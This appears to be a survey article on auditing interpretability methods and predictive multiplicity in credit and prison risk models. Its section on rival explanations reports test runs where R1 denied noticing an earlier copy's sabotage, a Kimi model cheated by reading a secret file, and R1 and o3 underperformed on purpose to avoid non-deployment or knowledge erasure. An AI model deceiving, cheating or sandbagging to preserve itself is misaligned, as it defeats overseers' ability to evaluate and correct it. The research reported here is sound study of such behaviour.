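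In 2024, a researcher who helped develop the method described below posed this situation as a problem called discriminating behaviourally identical classifiers. Two classifiers give the same output on every input from a restricted source, and the auditor has labelled examples only from that source. The auditor must work out which classifier will be more accurate on the full range of inputs, if necessary by examining their internal activity.

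The problem has two versions. In the relaxed version, the auditor may also see inputs on which the classifiers disagree, but not their labels. With the toy rules, the auditor would see a blue circle and the two conflicting answers without being told which is right. In the hard version, the auditor has no classification data from outside the restricted source, and so sees only red circles and blue squares. Both versions allow unrelated unlabelled data, such as the general text used to train a language model.

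#### SHIFT

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tried to solve a simple case of the hard version with a method called SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming). It relies on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. If *x* is the list of numbers that a layer produces for some input, a sparse autoencoder approximates it as

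*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *v*ᵢ,

where *b* is a constant, each *v*ᵢ is a fixed direction called a feature, and *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the strength of that feature for this input. Training makes the approximation close while keeping most of the strengths at zero. To interpret a feature, a person reads the texts on which it is strongest. One that is active only on "she" and "her", for example, probably represents female pronouns.

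The training data were short professional biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted profession perfectly. Marks and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. They then estimated how much the classifier's loss would change if they set each feature to zero, and kept the 67 features with the largest effects. These estimates are a form of attribution, but they confirmed the features' importance by switching features off.

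They judged that 55 of the 67 features were about gender, not profession. They set these 55 to zero and then, as an optional step, retrained the classifier on the same biased biographies. The table gives the results on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. It also includes results for the larger Gemma-2-2B, where they removed 43 of 46 features.

| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: worst group |
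|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 18.0% |
| Judged features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Judged features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% means that gender no longer helped to predict the answer. The original classifier had mostly learned gender. After retraining, the edited classifier was about as accurate as one trained on balanced data, although it had seen no labelled biographies of female professors or male nurses. Retraining on the biased set did not make the classifier rely on gender again, because the gender features stayed off.

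Ranking features by their effect on the output matters because a network can represent a cue without using it. In a version of the digit experiment with only red and green ink, Khanzadeh and colleagues built bypass networks in which the pointer's unit correctly encoded the digit's size even when the ink did not match. The output depended on the ink and did not depend on that unit. An auditor who read only the unit would have concluded that the network used shape.

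#### Did the features come from data that separate the cues?

One objection to SHIFT is that it did not really solve the hard version of the problem. The sparse autoencoders and the interpretations of their features came from general text, which mentions plenty of female professors and male nurses. Gender and profession may have separate features only because that text includes such examples.

The researcher who posed the problem replied that he expects he could interpret the features about as well from the biased biographies alone. A feature active only on female pronouns would still be recognisable. It could instead represent female pronouns that refer to nurses, but he considers this far-fetched. He concedes that such alternatives could be harder to rule out in larger models and for subtler behaviour.

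His reply concerns the interpretation of the features, but the language model also learned from text in which the cues don't always occur together. A network trained from scratch on red circles and blue squares might have a single feature for "red circle", leaving no separate colour feature to remove. SHIFT should therefore be more useful for a classifier built on a broadly trained model than for a network that has only seen the biased data. Marks and colleagues claim only that SHIFT needs no additional labelled data.

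#### Was the task too easy?

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* shows that the experiment needed little understanding of how the model works. Removing only the 10 gender features at the model's input, where it has just looked up each word, raised accuracy to 85.6%, compared with 88.5% when all 55 features were removed. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and training an ordinary classifier on the rest gave 93.7%.

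So the experiment shows that removing features can work, but not that it works better than simpler methods. SHIFT may have succeeded because it had the same effect as deleting gendered words, in which case it could fail wherever word deletion fails. It still has one advantage over word deletion, which requires a developer to know already that gender is the shortcut. A person reading a list of influential features could discover a shortcut that nobody suspected.

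#### "True" and "what people believe"

The researcher who posed the problem doubts that SHIFT would work on the two classifiers of statements. One might have a feature for "true", and the other a feature for "true according to smart humans". An interpreter names a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, and these two features would be active together on every text that people can check. He thinks the auditor could find it as hard to tell the features apart as to tell the classifiers apart.

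He is more hopeful about cases in which the wrong classifier has to use information that the right one can ignore. Suppose a system predicts whether a diamond is still in a vault, and its training labels come from security cameras. A classifier that predicts what the cameras will show has to represent the cameras, but one that tracks the diamond doesn't. Distinguishing a feature for cameras from a feature for diamonds should be much easier than distinguishing truth from informed opinion.

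### What later work has added

*SAEBench* (2025) turned SHIFT into an automatic test of sparse autoencoders. Its score is the share of the possible improvement that removing features achieves,

(*A*removed − *A*original) / (*A*balanced − *A*original),

where *A* is accuracy on the intended task. By this formula, the Pythia classifier in the table would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86, before retraining. But the benchmark chooses features with a probe trained to detect the unwanted cue. It measures whether an autoencoder has separate features for two known cues, and leaves out the step in which a person notices a cue that should not be there.

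Removing features that look like shortcuts does not always help. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examines classifiers built on sparse-autoencoder features that did badly under distribution shift. The researchers had the language model o1 rank the features by relevance, then removed the ones that looked spurious. If shortcuts had caused the failures, accuracy on the new data should have improved. They concluded from the results that shortcuts were not the main cause. A feature can represent the right property in familiar text but respond less reliably in unfamiliar text.

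*AuditBench* (2026) compared tools for finding hidden behaviours in 56 language models. Researchers had planted one of 14 behaviours in each model, and an AI agent questioned the model and tried to identify the behaviour. Agents did best with tools that only send prompts and read the replies. Tools that found relevant evidence inside a model often failed to help, because the agents used them too little, could not separate the evidence from noise, or did not turn it into a hypothesis.

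This result fits a rule of thumb in *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* that looking inside a model is unlikely to beat the best ordinary methods when a behaviour is easy to elicit and detect. The planted behaviours appear in a model's replies if an auditor asks the right question, so *AuditBench* doesn't settle how the tools compare when two models agree on every question an auditor can ask. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that results from planted behaviours depend strongly on how researchers trained the test models, so those results also need careful interpretation.

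Looking inside a model may also leave several explanations that fit, as Méloux and colleagues found with their small XOR network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that such explanations can differ without limit on new inputs, so the auditor faces the original problem again. An auditor who has found an explanation inside a model should therefore use it to predict the output for an input nobody has tried, then run the model on that input to check the prediction.

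The most recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), says it is still unclear whether current methods for looking inside models are good enough to catch the serious failures that behavioural tests miss. In the biographies case, looking inside a small classifier exposed a shortcut. Nobody has yet shown that this approach can separate "true" from "what people believe" in a model more knowledgeable than its auditors.

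### Two explanations for one model's misbehaviour

The same problem arises with a single model when two motives would explain the same action. A motive here is the consideration the behaviour depends on, whether or not the model experiences anything. If a coding agent puts a bug into the program that monitors it, it may be trying to escape oversight or may have made an ordinary mistake, and these call for different responses.

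In 2026, researchers practised telling such explanations apart on models that had misbehaved in test scenarios. They mainly used controlled changes to the prompt for which the rival explanations predicted different behaviour, just as a blue circle can distinguish a model that relies on shape from one that relies on colour.

In one scenario, DeepSeek's R1 finds a note from an earlier copy of itself. The copy had made an evaluation too easy, to stop the military from using the model in autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 answered no in 46.9% of runs. It might have been acting on an objection to the weapons or staying consistent with its earlier copy. When the researchers kept the objection but changed the note's author to a whistleblowing employee, the rate fell to 7.4%, which suggests that R1 had been staying consistent with its earlier copy.

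R1's written reasoning expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in both versions (12.2% and 16.6%), which counts against another possible explanation, that R1 trusted a note from its own copy more than one from a stranger. Repeatedly replacing the sentences about the earlier copy as R1 wrote its reasoning lowered the deception rate from 46.9% to 33.0%. Consistency therefore seems to be part of the explanation, though probably not all of it.

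#### How a controlled change can mislead

One reason for a model's behavior can hide the effect of another. Moonshot's model Kimi K2.5 was asked to improve a funding email for a company in Myanmar whose product a client used to spy on a population. It warned the investors in 65% of runs. Changing the company's country to Sweden hardly affected this (59%). But after the researchers removed the ethical and legal concerns and a sign that the company was misleading investors, the same change reduced warnings from 19% to 3%. The country did matter, but the other reasons had been enough without it. Suppressing one cue in an image can mislead an auditor in the same way when the network has a good substitute.

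A change that removes one cue can also introduce another. Another Kimi model often cheated at guessing a secret number by reading the file that contained it. When the researchers presented the task as a casual game instead of a serious test, cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5%. But the model's reasoning showed that it now sometimes treated the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which encouraged cheating. Removing the test framing alone may therefore have reduced cheating by more than 20.3 percentage points.

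Asking the model for its reasons is a poor substitute for changing the prompt. The cheating model called reading the file legitimate 80% of the time when it had just done so itself, but never when the same actions were presented as someone else's.

#### The dispute over o3

The researchers also studied a mathematics test on which R1 and OpenAI's o3 sometimes did badly on purpose. The model read in a document that developers would not deploy it, and would erase its knowledge of arithmetic, if it scored above 50%. It might have been trying to avoid these consequences, or it might have thought the user wanted a low score. When the researchers made the user's wishes clearer, the deliberate errors largely disappeared. They concluded that confusion about what the user wanted explained nearly all of these errors in both models.

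A researcher who had worked on an earlier study of o3 objected that this test could not distinguish between the explanations. Clearer instructions should reduce a confused model's errors, but they could also outweigh a model's wish to avoid the consequences of a high score. The earlier study varied those consequences instead, and o3 underperformed mainly when a high score threatened its deployment or its knowledge.

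The investigators replied that confusion could explain this pattern too. The prompt included a sentence saying that the user wanted to see whether the model could be deployed, which might have suggested that a low score was welcome, but only if a high score ruled out deployment. The two sides could test their explanations by removing that sentence, because they expected different results. If confusion was the cause, the consequences would no longer matter.

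The critic had already run such tests, with 200 runs for each version. In many versions without the sentence, o3 still underperformed when a high score threatened its deployment or its knowledge, but not when a high score had unrelated consequences. The investigators agreed that this answered their objection and said they had overstated their conclusion about o3. The critic claimed only that confusion could not explain all of o3's deliberate errors, and the results do not show what share of them had another cause.

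## What follows when equally accurate models would decide a person's case differently?

A loan applicant gets a decision from one model and never learns what an equally accurate one would have decided. The same is true of a job applicant whom software screens out, or a prisoner whose risk score affects parole. In these settings, multiplicity raises the question of what the institution owes the person.

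### How many people does the choice affect?

Suppose a lender can choose among three models, each right about four of these five applicants, and it uses Model 1.

| Applicant | Would repay? | Model 1 (in use) | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| Ben | Yes | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| Carla | No | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| Dev | Yes | Approve | Approve | Approve |
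| Ella | No | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Marx and colleagues give two ways to measure the effect of the lender's choice. Ambiguity is the share of people on whom near-optimal models disagree. It is 60% here, because Model 2 would change the outcomes for Ana and Ben, and Model 3 would change those for Ana and Carla. Discrepancy is the largest share of outcomes that would change if the lender switched to a single other model. It is 40%, because either switch would change two of the five outcomes.

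Let *h*₀ be the model in use and *h* any model in the Rashomon set, and let 1[…] equal 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Then, for *n* people,

ambiguity = (1/*n*) Σ max over *h* of 1[ *h*(*x*ᵢ) ≠ *h*₀(*x*ᵢ) ],

discrepancy = max over *h* of (1/*n*) Σ 1[ *h*(*x*ᵢ) ≠ *h*₀(*x*ᵢ) ].

Ambiguity can use a different competing model for each person, while discrepancy uses the same one for everybody, so ambiguity is never lower than discrepancy. Ambiguity matters to an applicant who wants to contest a decision, and discrepancy matters to a lender about to replace its model.

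A sample of models can miss conflicts, so Marx and colleagues compute ambiguity exactly for linear classifiers. For each person, they find the most accurate classifier that makes the opposite prediction, and they count the person if that classifier's error is within the tolerance. On a public dataset about defendants assessed with COMPAS, ambiguity was 44% among classifiers within one percentage point of the best. One of those classifiers alone changed more than 17% of the best classifier's predictions.

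*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends ambiguity and discrepancy to risk scores. The dataset with the highest ambiguity was not the one with the highest discrepancy, and both figures depended on the performance measure used to define "near-optimal". An auditor who reports either figure therefore has to state the tolerance, the class of models and the performance measure.

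### An example from Catalan prisons

Prisons in Catalonia have used software called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate the risk that an inmate will return to prison within five years of release. Staff consider its rating in their own evaluations, which can affect parole. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built alternatives to RisCanvi using data on about 17,500 releases between 2010 and 2019.

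Their models are scoring systems that add up whole-number points for 43 features, constrained so that progress in rehabilitation can never raise the score. They first looked for the most accurate system, then searched among systems within one percentage point of its error for those with the smallest gaps in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. Ten runs of this search produced 78 models.

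Two randomly chosen models agreed about a person 91% of the time among 1,881 people released in 2019, and all 78 models agreed on nearly 70% of the people. The models differed considerably in the points they gave for each feature, which means many different scoring rules led to the same predictions. Most disagreements concerned people whose scores were close to the threshold.

Singh and Castillo also calculate how low the agreement could have been. If *r* of *K* models are wrong about a person, *r*(*K* − *r*) pairs disagree about that person. Disagreement is greatest when the errors are spread evenly over people, and with an average error rate *L*, average agreement is then about

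1 − 2*L*(1 − *L*) × *K*/(*K* − 1).

This gives 54% for 78 models with an error rate of 35%, roughly that of the systems before the search for smaller gaps. The observed figure was 91%, which means the models mostly made mistakes about the same people.

The 30% of people on whom the models disagreed is not directly comparable with the 44% for COMPAS. Marx and colleagues got the 44% by searching for a conflicting model for each person, while Singh and Castillo got the 30% by counting conflicts among 78 models that also had to meet other requirements. Singh and Castillo could find more conflicts by searching for each person, which they leave for future work.

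### An arbitrary choice or an opportunity?

The lender can't tell Ana that accuracy required turning her down, because two equally accurate models would have approved her. Marx and colleagues conclude that people in her position should have a say in which model is used and be able to contest its decision. Prisoners can seldom contest such decisions, and as Singh and Castillo point out, they usually can't see the scoring rule, let alone the alternatives to it.

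One objection is that every procedure has to draw a line somewhere, and an equally good procedure would put some people on the other side of it. With enough alternatives, nearly everyone could be in that position. In Marx and colleagues' example of four linear classifiers with 75% accuracy, ambiguity is 100%, so the models disagree about every case. If everyone can make the same complaint, it doesn't help the lender decide whose case to reconsider. The demand for justification is more useful when it concerns models that the institution could realistically have chosen. In Catalonia, limiting it this way would single out about three people in ten.

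Others see the freedom to choose among equally accurate models as an opportunity to reduce gaps between groups. Suppose Ana and Carla are the only women among the five applicants. Model 1 approves neither, Model 2 approves one, and Model 3 approves both. A less discriminatory alternative is a model that serves the lender's purpose equally well with a smaller gap between groups. A lender that looks only at accuracy has no reason to search for one, and could pick Model 1 by chance.

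However, equally accurate models can cost the lender different amounts. Model 1's mistake loses the lender a good customer, while Model 3's mistake gives Carla a loan she won't repay. The lender could reasonably argue that Model 3 is not an equivalent alternative.

A gap in error rates between groups can also shrink without anyone searching for a better model. In the Catalan training data, the false positive rates of the most accurate scoring systems differed by up to 30 points between groups. On the people released in 2019, the same systems' largest gaps averaged only 2.5 points in false positives and 5.9 in false negatives. The search reduced the larger gap only slightly, to about 5 points. An auditor should therefore test a model on new cases before concluding that it is less discriminatory.

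A search of this kind gives an institution a reason for its choice of model, but it doesn't determine how to decide each person's case. All 78 Catalan models came from the search for smaller gaps, and they still gave conflicting predictions for 30% of the people.

### Does the law require a search?

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex and other characteristics. For nearly 50 years, federal regulators also applied it to disparate impact, meaning policies that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. This doctrine gave lenders a reason to look for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap between groups, because such a model would weaken their justification for the one in use.

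On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a final rule that changes how Regulation B treats disparate impact, effective 21 July, according to the agency's summary reproduced in congress.wiki's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The rule states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow an "effects test", another name for disparate-impact liability. WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations* explains that the agency took this position because the act's wording, unlike that of some other anti-discrimination laws, does not provide for such liability. Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August. Federal credit regulation therefore no longer supports a duty to search for less discriminatory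 models.

This may not last. On 29 October, the National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued to overturn the rule, as their lawyers announced in Rouzer (2026), *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. It was the second such suit, and it is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's reading of the act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. Lenders also have to follow state law, and California, Massachusetts and New Jersey have strict anti-discrimination rules of their own, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*.

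The EU's AI Act classifies the prediction of reoffending as a high-risk use and requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. The EU's data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with significant effects. As Singh and Castillo describe them, these provisions don't entitle a person to the most favourable of several equally accurate models. Someone who claims discrimination also has to produce initial evidence of it, which is difficult without access to the models.

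### Averaging, abstaining or deciding in the person's favour

A majority vote of the lender's three models would be right about all five applicants, because each model is wrong about a different person. Real models gain less from voting when their errors overlap, as they did in Catalonia. An average of several models is also harder to explain to an applicant than a single scoring rule. The choice of a small ensemble is still arbitrary, since another ensemble from the same training procedure could decide a close case differently.

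Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, propose auditing case by case and sending unstable decisions to a person. If *f*ₖ(*x*) is the probability that model *k* gives for case *x*, and *f̄*(*x*) is the average over the ensemble, the score is

|*f̄*(*x*) − ½| − average of |*f*ₖ(*x*) − *f*ₖ(*v*)|,

where each *v* is a slightly altered copy of the case. The first term, the ensemble margin, measures how far the average is from a tie. The second measures how much small changes to the input affect the models' outputs. Suppose three models put an applicant's chance of repaying at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and small changes move these figures by 0.05 on average. The score is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. For another applicant, with chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and an average movement of 0.08, it is 0.02. With a threshold of 0.2, the lender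 would accept the first prediction and review the second.

In one test, Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned 100 BERT models to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The models' averaged answer was wrong in about 17% of cases. The audit's threshold allowed up to about a third of cases to go to a reviewer. With a single model, the audit missed about 40% of the model's errors. With three models it missed 25%, and with all 100 it missed 15%, though ten were enough for most of the improvement. The analysis assumes that the reviewer is always right, which is optimistic for prisons, since Singh and Castillo cite evidence that experts and laypeople tend to overestimate the risk of reoffending. The audit also misses any error that the models share with confidence.

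Singh and Castillo prefer to resolve doubt in the inmate's favour. Their policy gives each person the lowest of the 78 models' risk scores, so it predicts reoffending only if every model does. The table shows the results for people released in 2019. The last two columns give the share of non-reoffenders predicted to be high-risk and the share of reoffenders predicted to be low-risk.

| Method | Accuracy | False positives | False negatives |
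|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 71.5% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| Most accurate scoring systems | 64.6% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest score from 78 models | 71.2% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

Compared with the most accurate scoring systems, the policy would have wrongly labelled about 200 fewer people as likely to reoffend and missed about 77 more who did. Whether this is better depends on how you weigh longer imprisonment against a new crime. Most people in the test did not reoffend, so almost any method that lowers predicted risk would improve accuracy. A higher threshold on one model might have done as well, but Singh and Castillo did not include that in their comparison. They limit their argument to punitive decisions, where overestimating risk harms the person being assessed.

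### Making models agree

Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, edit the models' predictions until the conflicts largely disappear. Their main method, pairwise reconciliation, repeats these steps:

1. Find the two models whose predicted probabilities differ most on a set of cases with known outcomes.
2. Select the cases on which one model's prediction is well above the other's.
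3. Identify the model with the larger error on those cases.
4. Shift that model's predictions, and keep the shift only if it reduces the error.
5. Apply the same shift to new cases on which the two models differ in the same direction.

If *p* is the model's average prediction on the selected cases, *y* the actual rate of the outcome and *m* the original average prediction of all the models, the shift is

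λ(*y* − *p*) + (1 − λ)(*m* − *p*).

The weight λ sets how much the shift depends on the outcomes and how much on the other models. If *p* is 0.70, *y* is 0.40, *m* is 0.50 and λ is ½, the shift is −0.25, and the model's average prediction becomes 0.45.

Haghighat and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, including COMPAS, with 25 models for each. The share of cases on which two models' predictions differed by more than 0.05 fell by 91% to nearly 100%. Accuracy changed by −0.7% to +2.6% relative to averaging the original models.

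They acknowledge that reconciliation may not correct a bias that all the models share, so they add local patching, which moves a model's prediction towards the outcomes of similar people. They measure the result by the average absolute difference between a prediction and the outcomes of 30 similar cases. Reconciliation alone reduced this difference by 1% to 5%, and adding patching reduced it by 6% to 14%. But a simple majority vote, which corrects no bias, reduced it more than any of their methods on all four datasets. Extreme predictions can score better on this measure than accurate ones. If 70% of similar people repay, a prediction of 100% has an average difference of 0.30, compared with 0.42 for the accurate prediction of 70%. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that patching removes shared bias.

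#### Agreement without coordination

Models can also come to agree without anyone editing them. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, compare two independently trained models with their average, *f̄*, which serves as the anchor. If MSE is a model's mean squared error and *D* is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions, then

*D* = 2 [ MSE(*f*₁) + MSE(*f*₂) − 2 MSE(*f̄*) ].

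Two models can therefore differ greatly only if averaging them would reduce the error substantially. A neural network with 2*n* internal units can represent the average of two networks with *n* units each. Write *R*(*n*) for the lowest error possible with *n* units. If each network's error is within ε of *R*(*n*), it follows that

*D* ≤ 4 [ *R*(*n*) − *R*(2*n*) + ε ].

A developer can make independently trained networks agree by increasing their size until doubling it again barely reduces the error, provided training finds nearly the best network of each size. Eaton and colleagues prove similar results for boosted models, regression trees and some ensembles.

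The bound concerns the average difference, so it doesn't guarantee the same decision for each person. Suppose doubling the size would reduce the error from 0.200 to 0.195, and ε is zero. Then *D* is at most 0.02, which allows a typical difference of 0.14. One model could give an applicant a 45% chance of repaying and the other 59%, which fall on opposite sides of a 50% threshold.

Models can also agree without being accurate. Eaton and colleagues describe ensembles built from a pool in which nearly every model is useless and a very few are perfect. Small ensembles drawn from this pool will usually agree closely and all be wrong.

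#### Is the arbitrariness gone?

If one model overestimates the risk for a group of people and the outcomes show it, correcting the model removes a real error along with the disagreement. When there are too few similar people to show which model is right, the agreed prediction depends on which models the developer started with, which cases supplied the outcomes, and the value of λ. Another developer could make equally reasonable choices and reach a different consensus.

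Haghighat and colleagues measure disagreement between models within one reconciled group. Their figures don't show whether two groups, trained and reconciled separately, would make the same decision about the same person. An auditor could test this by repeating the whole procedure on new samples and measuring the ambiguity across the final models. If ambiguity stays high, the decisions are still arbitrary and reconciliation has only made that harder to see.

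Haghighat and colleagues describe the reconciled predictions as "more difficult to challenge than any single model". That helps the lender, but Ana could lose her best argument, which is that two equally accurate models would have approved her. The lender can avoid this by keeping the original predictions and telling applicants and reviewers when those predictions conflicted.

### One model, different audit verdicts

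Even a single trained model can make different decisions on different computers, because chips and software round numbers differently. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, tested whether this affects fairness audits. They varied the numerical settings on four tasks, concerning income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmission, while keeping the models, records, thresholds and audit code fixed.

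Changing only the arithmetic had little effect. A language model with 4 billion parameters made 204,204 decisions, and all of them were the same in standard 32-bit arithmetic as in 64-bit. A faster mode with coarser rounding changed 41 decisions on one Nvidia chip and 39 on another, and only some people were affected on both chips. No verdicts changed in the audits that Zhang and Chu had planned in advance.

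Settings that developers use to run models more cheaply had a larger effect. A model with 24 billion parameters classified 54% of people as employed when it used 8-bit numbers, compared with 45% at 32 bits. The gap between men and women in this rate fell from 5.7 to 4.2 points. The study's limit was 5 points, so the model failed the audit at 32 bits and passed at 8. But when Zhang and Chu made both versions classify the same number of people as employed, the gap at 8 bits was 5.4 points, and that version failed too. They conclude that the audit's result depends on the settings, not that 8-bit numbers make the model fairer.

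At the thresholds fixed in advance, the only pass-or-fail verdicts that changed were so close to the limit that a different sample of people could also have changed them. No verdict changed under the four-fifths rule, a US hiring guideline that treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate.

Zhang and Chu recommend that the auditor, not the company, list the acceptable numerical settings before scoring anyone. The auditor then runs the model at least twice under each setting and reports the range of every statistic separately from its sampling error. If the verdict changes within that range, the auditor should audit the exact settings in use or require the company to narrow them.
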